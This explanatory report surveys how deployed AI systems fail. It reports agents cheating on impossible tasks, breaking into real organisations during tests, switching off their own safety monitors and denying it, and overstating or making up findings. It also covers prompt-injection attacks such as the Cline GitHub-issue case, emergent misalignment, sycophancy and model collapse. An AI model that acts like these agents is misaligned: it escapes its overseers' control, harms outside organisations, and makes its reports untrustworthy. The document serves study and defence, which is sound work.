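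Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, its version of the program made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and refused to join, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board during the attack quickly took part.

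The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations over six runs. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

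Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread randomly, someone who read 3,000 transcripts would have had a 12% chance of finding at least one. The chance was probably lower, because four of the six came from the same exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company's systems in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but decided it was not, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

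In September, Anthropic reported on four incidents, all in tests run by the same partner. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also traced break-ins by their models to test environments with unintended internet access. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations its agents might have affected.

### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Anthropic judged in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. There is a good case for this judgment. Claude used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had been told that it was in a simulation and should attack whatever it found there. Checking the connection beforehand would have prevented all three break-ins.

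But an open connection harms other organisations only if the model is capable enough to use it. Anthropic began this kind of testing in February 2025, and the earliest incidents it reported in July date from April 2026. That delay would fit a flaw that caused no harm until models became more capable, although Anthropic does not say whether similar connections were open during the earlier tests. In Hopkins's terms, the open connection and the model's skill were both but-for causes.

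Misconfiguration also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, or what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that testers there deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and that it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic may also have revised its July conclusion, since noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* presents the company's later assessment as a correction.

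The OpenAI case depended much more on skill, because the agents had to discover flaws that nobody knew about. But ability was only part of the cause. The internal model that led the break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents played a smaller part. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had reinforced cheating that involved searching for hidden files and probing network settings, and that this cheating became more common during the run. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. When OpenAI repeated the exercises, it found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor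 of more than 100.

The model's ability to break out therefore mattered only because training had also made it inclined to try and nothing in the test stopped it. An impossible task may be enough to trigger similar behaviour elsewhere. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the problem set, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs said it had used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

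### Whether greater ability also repairs flaws

Some failures become less common as models improve. Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped when it realised its target was real, and a model that understands its situation better should make fewer such mistakes. But Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI said in its 2025 announcement that many machine-learning problems fade as models improve. It said scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, is an exception because a more capable model should be better at hiding it.

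This makes a decline in visible faults hard to interpret. Apollo Research reports that visible misbehaviour is declining in the leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think the grader rewards. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

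METR's worry is reasonable, but if both more cheating and less cheating count as bad signs, test results alone can't show whether models are learning to evade monitoring. METR thinks checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not normally get before a release.

Developers can also use capable models to find flaws. OpenAI is using its models to attack its own sandboxes continuously, so that staff can close holes before an agent under test finds them. The internet's early operators could not test their systems against an intruder in advance this way. The method works only if the attacking model is about as capable as the one under test and reports what it finds.

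OpenAI also uses AI to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff to signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run these monitors on the tests in which the agents broke into Hugging Face. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, but even a weaker version might have detected some misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

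Agents have since interfered with monitoring. On 3 October 2026, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

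A repair may also have created a new flaw. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

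## Wider AI deployment: new settings, more copies, more connections

An AI model whose abilities stay the same can start to cause harm when people use it more, give it new work or connect it to other models. Tests before release cover few of these conditions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

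### Forecasting the worst query

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and instructions for making chlorine gas once. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Two queries that were both refused in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, but a pass-or-fail test doesn't record the difference. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that didn't occur in the test.

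1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query. Testers can collect many answers and count the harmful ones, or calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to how rare it is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the line should have the form ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where one query in *n* scores ψ or higher.
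4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The factor is then 0.75, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
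|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A developer whose worst test query produced a harmful answer about once in 1,000 tries should therefore expect a million queries to include one that does so about once in 18 tries. The line also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer across the whole deployment. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

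Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error across all settings was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

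The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as queries in deployment and that attackers do not adapt to the model, so it deals only with growth in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues think forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their experiments covered at most about a thousandfold. Ten queries also provide no information about a kind of query too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that safety training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the shape of the tail, so a forecast may still be too low for the worst case.

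### A hospital model away from home

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplied software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUC of only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

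Epic's definition of sepsis also contributed to the gap, along with the new setting. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well against that definition by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which is of little use to them.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the setting better, because it used one definition of sepsis for 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four. A second version, tuned by each system on its own past patients, did better everywhere but still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, while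 Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold.

The second version also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood tests. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, which was the situation in 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Epic tells hospitals about this limit, whereas nobody had declared the limits of the unit reused on Ariane 5.

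### Fine-tuning for a new job

Companies often adapt a general model to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers, including some about harming people or taking over the world, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers.

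Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it was asked for quick ways to make money and gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people checking the training data are more likely to miss subtle errors.

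Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that a pattern associated with toxic characters had become stronger. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. On this account, the flaw is that the original model learned to imitate such characters from its training text, and fine-tuning is the trigger.

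Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' best-known rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. They asked copies of one of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

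Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided emergent misalignment in five of the seven training runs where it appeared by stopping earlier, after the model had learned at least 90% of the task. They conclude that good training practice can prevent the problem. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test during training for misbehaviour unrelated to the task, and a company that wants a coding assistant may test only the code it writes. Their "safe" stopping points are those where the tests found no statistically significant harm, which does not rule out rare harm.

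The repair may be less reliable than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues removed the misbehaviour caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on alternating good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to correct the model and even protect it against further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could corrupt the model again.

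Ordinary human writing seems less dangerous than these artificial training sets. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar internal patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. A company that fine-tunes on text written by other models may therefore have more reason to worry than one that uses human writing.

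### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies may give only limited protection against shared flaws, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and more choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

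Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answers are wrong. Every good model would then appear to make the same mistake, which would also help explain why accurate models agree more. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with ratings made by people.

Developers often use one model to grade another. Suppose a model and its grader both get the same 150 of 1,000 questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of them. The grader then marks 90 wrong answers as right, compared with 50 if their errors were random. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a grader marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of model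 and grader against known answers.

Asking more models the same question does not necessarily produce a more accurate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

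Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, the share would have been 0.3%. As in a fleet of devices with correlated failures, the average number of rejections is the same, but they fall more often on the same applicants.

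### Agents that work together

When AI agents pass work to one another, one agent's error becomes part of the conditions the next works under. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching process, also used to model epidemics, to calculate when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. The same arithmetic applies to accidental errors. Suppose each agent sends its work to five others, and each recipient repeats an error 15% of the time. Each error then causes 0.75 new ones on average, and the chain dies out after reaching about four agents. If each agent instead sends its work to eight others, each error causes 1.2 new ones on average and can spread through the whole network, even though the agents have not changed.

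Experiments have found smaller effects on the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams of agents had error rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The paper also gives a much larger figure, 4 to 17, which measures the extra computing work caused by poor coordination rather than the number of wrong answers. Teams that checked results limited errors better than teams whose agents worked separately.

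Many of the failures come from how people set up the team of agents. Cemri and colleagues examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks and found 14 ways they failed. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. Teams often did little better than a single agent.

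Failures also tend to combine, as Perrow would have expected. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divided teamwork into four stages and found that 67% of failed runs broke down in at least two of them, and that failures at the integration stage never occurred alone.

Agents that each work as intended can also cause harm together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that agents based on language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that trading agents copy one another. None of the academic trading systems it reviewed was described as having trading limits or a kill switch outside the language model. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was an independent safeguard of this kind.

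### Evidence from real use

The sepsis model performed poorly in hospitals, but the evidence for emergent misalignment, shared errors and agents' pricing comes from experiments. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) came closer to real use by giving agents real email accounts, chat access and control of computers in a live laboratory. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some also reported finishing tasks when they had not. The study describes 11 selected cases, so it shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

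Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is in public use on a much larger scale. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents over eight months. The agents' collective behaviour followed many of the same statistical patterns as that of human communities. This is weak evidence about failures, because the study measured those patterns rather than harm, and people may have written some of the posts.

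The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage together, but they were being tested, not in ordinary use. So far, there is much stronger evidence that connected agents can fail together than that they often do so when customers use them.

### Catching failures while they are small

Developers can release a model in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its rule updates. Suppose a service will have a billion uses a day and one use in a million triggers a flaw. A release to 1% of users produces about ten failures on the first day instead of 1,000, and the developer can halt the release if it spots them. Early users also supply real queries, which partly closes the gap between tests and deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic and updating the forecast as use grows, so that a developer can estimate how much longer the risk will stay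 low.

This is a strong reason not to assume that a flaw missed in testing must end in disaster, but it applies better to some triggers than to others. If one use in a billion triggers the flaw, the same 1% release would take about 100 days on average to produce one failure. A small release can also miss failures that depend on connections. In the network where each agent sends its work to eight others, an error that only the new version makes would die out almost at once if only 1% of agents ran that version. Developers could instead test a full-sized network in isolation, although simulated users may not behave like real ones.

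Someone also has to recognise the failure. A person who asks for weapon instructions and gets them will not complain, and a monitoring model may miss the same errors as the model it monitors.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it quickly by replacing it for everyone at once, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Even when a better version exists, customers may be slow to switch. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The four health systems in the 2026 study did switch, but they could not turn off the alerts to test both versions silently, because they depended on the alerts to care for patients.

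## Attackers and user feedback in deployed AI

Releasing a model in stages helps a developer catch failures that users run into by chance and complain about. But an attacker can wait until the release is complete, and if early users like a failure, their feedback will make it look like a success.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes instructions, such as "summarise this email", and adds the material to work on. The model receives both as one piece of text. In prompt injection, someone adds text to the material, and the model treats it as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. This design makes a trust assumption, as email did by not verifying senders. It is safe only while nobody who writes the material wants to give the model orders.

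In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from everything before it. Developers can mark which text is data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

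The flaw mattered little when chatbots could only reply to the person using them. A planted instruction might produce a wrong or odd answer, which that person could ignore. An AI agent can also send messages, run programs or spend money. If it handles a company's email, anyone who knows the address can send it instructions. An attacker now has something to gain from fooling the agent, even if it is no easier to fool than the chatbot was.

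Attackers can also keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. He advises operators to log what their agents do, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones can serve as a warning.

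### The Cline release

Cline is an AI coding assistant that programmers install from npm, a public library of software packages. Its developers used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. According to the AI Incident Database, someone reportedly used prompt injection against this agent, together with a weakness in Cline's automated build system, to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog's account, the injected text was in the title of a report.

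At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, the attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, describes a single change, which made the package also install OpenClaw, another AI agent. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once. Cline said it had found no evidence of exposed user data and that OpenClaw was not malicious.

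The attacker could have put something much worse in the package. Cline's agent only had to read and sort reports, but anyone on the internet could write them, and the agent ran where an intruder could work towards the publishing credentials.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. Since developers can't be sure of preventing the trick, they should limit what it can achieve. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger was not allowed to publish Cline's software, so an agent reading a stranger's report should not have been able to publish it either.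 Ordinary software should enforce the limit, because a model can be tricked into breaking a rule.

The rule makes agents less useful, because much of their value comes from acting on what other people send. An email assistant that follows it can draft a reply to a customer but cannot issue the refund the customer asks for. David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

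Defences against planted instructions had improved enough to work well by July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026). However, researchers at Seoul National University and two other organisations found that most of these defences miss falsified facts, such as a wrong name for the author of a message. The agent then carries on with the user's task but relies on the attacker's false information. Asking the user to approve each risky step is of limited help, because the agent's explanation relies on the same false facts. Limiting the agent's privileges still helps, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

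In the same month, four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing their own prompt injection tools. David C fears a repeat of what happened with an attack on databases. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of those sites were protected.

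### Abler attackers

AI also helps people attack systems that contain no AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

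Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results. At ten minutes of review per four hours of work, one operator could in principle supervise 24 such tasks at once.

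The real number was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle may not last, since Anthropic also wrote that AI models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months in its tests.

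The group mostly used standard, freely available hacking tools, so AI mainly replaced skilled labour. This threatens the many poorly protected organisations that have been safe only because breaking in was not worth the effort. Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time and earns $2,000, so criminals have no reason to attempt it. If AI does 80% of the work at little cost, the expense falls to about $1,000 and the organisation becomes a target, even though its own systems have not changed.

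This is Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product, and the company can see only what people do with Claude. The account is therefore good evidence that such campaigns are possible, but not of how common they are.

### What defenders gain

Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it useful to defenders. Its staff used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the investigation. The company urges security teams to try AI for detecting threats and finding weaknesses in their systems.

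Developers have a clear advantage because they can search their code before anyone else sees it. A single repair then protects everyone who installs the new version. Shared blind spots are a problem when one model checks another, but they may help here, because an attacker using a model similar to the developer's will tend to miss the same flaws.

Defenders lose some of their advantage whenever a better model comes out. Attackers can immediately use it to find and exploit flaws in existing software, while developers have to write a repair, test it and persuade people to install it. If customers install updates once a month, a repair takes about 15 days on average to reach them once it is released. Defenders should therefore do best with software that companies maintain and update automatically, and worst with old equipment that nobody updates.

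### An update trained to please

Users can also change an AI model without meaning any harm, because developers train models on users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

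OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

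A small change in the weight given to user ratings can push a model toward flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favor flattery. Like the Millennium Bridge, the system has a threshold, in this case a weight of one third.

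OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test and trial results, and it relied on the results.

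The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem. A flattering model would get more approval in both training and the trial. CrowdStrike's checking program also had the same mistake it was meant to catch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial results look good.

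It is uncertain how much user ratings were to blame, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without the new signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may well enjoy a flattering answer and later regret acting on it, but the rating records only the enjoyment. Flattery does more damage in personal advice than in a recipe, and OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before.

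### Predictions that change their own data

The GPT-4o update went through the feedback loop only once, because OpenAI withdrew it before training another model on reactions to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers keep retraining models on reactions to earlier ones. The paper calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

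Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers would default if its predictions had no effect, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds *s* points to the actual rate through higher interest. Each time the bank retrains its model, it learns the rate that its last prediction produced:

next prediction = 5% + *s* × current prediction

The predictions settle only if *s* is below 1. With *s* = 0.5, a first prediction of 5% is followed by 7.5%, 8.75% and 9.4%, and the predictions settle at 10%. With *s* = 1.2, they go from 5% to 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and keep rising until nearly everyone defaults or the bank stops lending.

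Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Two other numbers describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise: β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ measures how strongly it curves around its lowest point. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

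and each round shrinks the remaining distance by at least that factor. Above the threshold, retraining may never settle.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. At 10%, the bank's predictions match the outcomes exactly, so an auditor comparing the two would find no error, yet half of the defaults happen only because the bank predicted them. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one are close together if the model's predictions affect the data weakly enough.

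Applicants may also respond by changing their finances to look safer. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining then solves the problem only until people adapt to the new model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data will approach stability however the data change in response to the model, so the threshold does not limit every training method. These theorems are more useful as a guide to what could go wrong than as a forecast for chatbots. The 2020 result requires a loss with a single, well-defined lowest point, which large neural networks do not have.

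### Training on other models' text

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and have mostly been able to assume that people wrote it. Models now write much of it too, so each generation learns partly from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that this can cause "model collapse", in which models first lose rare kinds of content and later produce text with little variety or resemblance to the original data.

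Sampling alone can eliminate rare content. Suppose each generation writes 1,000 documents, and the next learns only from those and copies their topic proportions perfectly. A topic that gets no documents in one generation disappears permanently. The table gives the approximate chance of this loss.

| Generations | Topic in 1 of 1,000 documents | Topic in 1 of 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
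| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuning each later generation on text the previous one had produced. Later generations kept some of what the first had learned but made more errors, including sentences the first would never have written. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

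Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that model collapse depends on throwing old data away. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when it was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. They also proved that accumulating data limits the error in a simple linear model. If each generation adds one unit of error under replacement, ten generations add ten units. Under accumulation, the *i*th generation adds at most about 1/*i*² units, because its output is a shrinking share of the training data, and the added error never exceeds 1.65 units in total.

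Even when old data was kept, models that generated pictures of faces in the same study slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also sets a stricter test, under which a model fails if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A series of models could fail this test even if their performance stayed the same from one generation to the next.

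Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unlikely because companies add to their data instead of deleting it, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the two papers are not independent.

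Later experiments suggest that the amount and kind of synthetic text both matter. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proved, for a simpler kind of prediction than language modelling, that a larger dataset can fail to improve a model if even 1% of the data is synthetic. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) tested chains of GPT-2 models and found that the share of synthetic text mattered most. Drawing the synthetic text from several models instead of one helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half was.

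The largest of these studies, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 language models and had more encouraging results. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third web text reworded by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. But the study covered only one generation, so it could not detect damage that builds up over several.

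A developer that keeps its older data and controls how much synthetic text it adds can therefore probably avoid a general collapse. Rare content is harder to protect, because a model can lose it while its average score stays the same or improves. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction with AI systems to become more valuable as models produce more of the text on the web, but such records can also be biased, as the GPT-4o ratings were.
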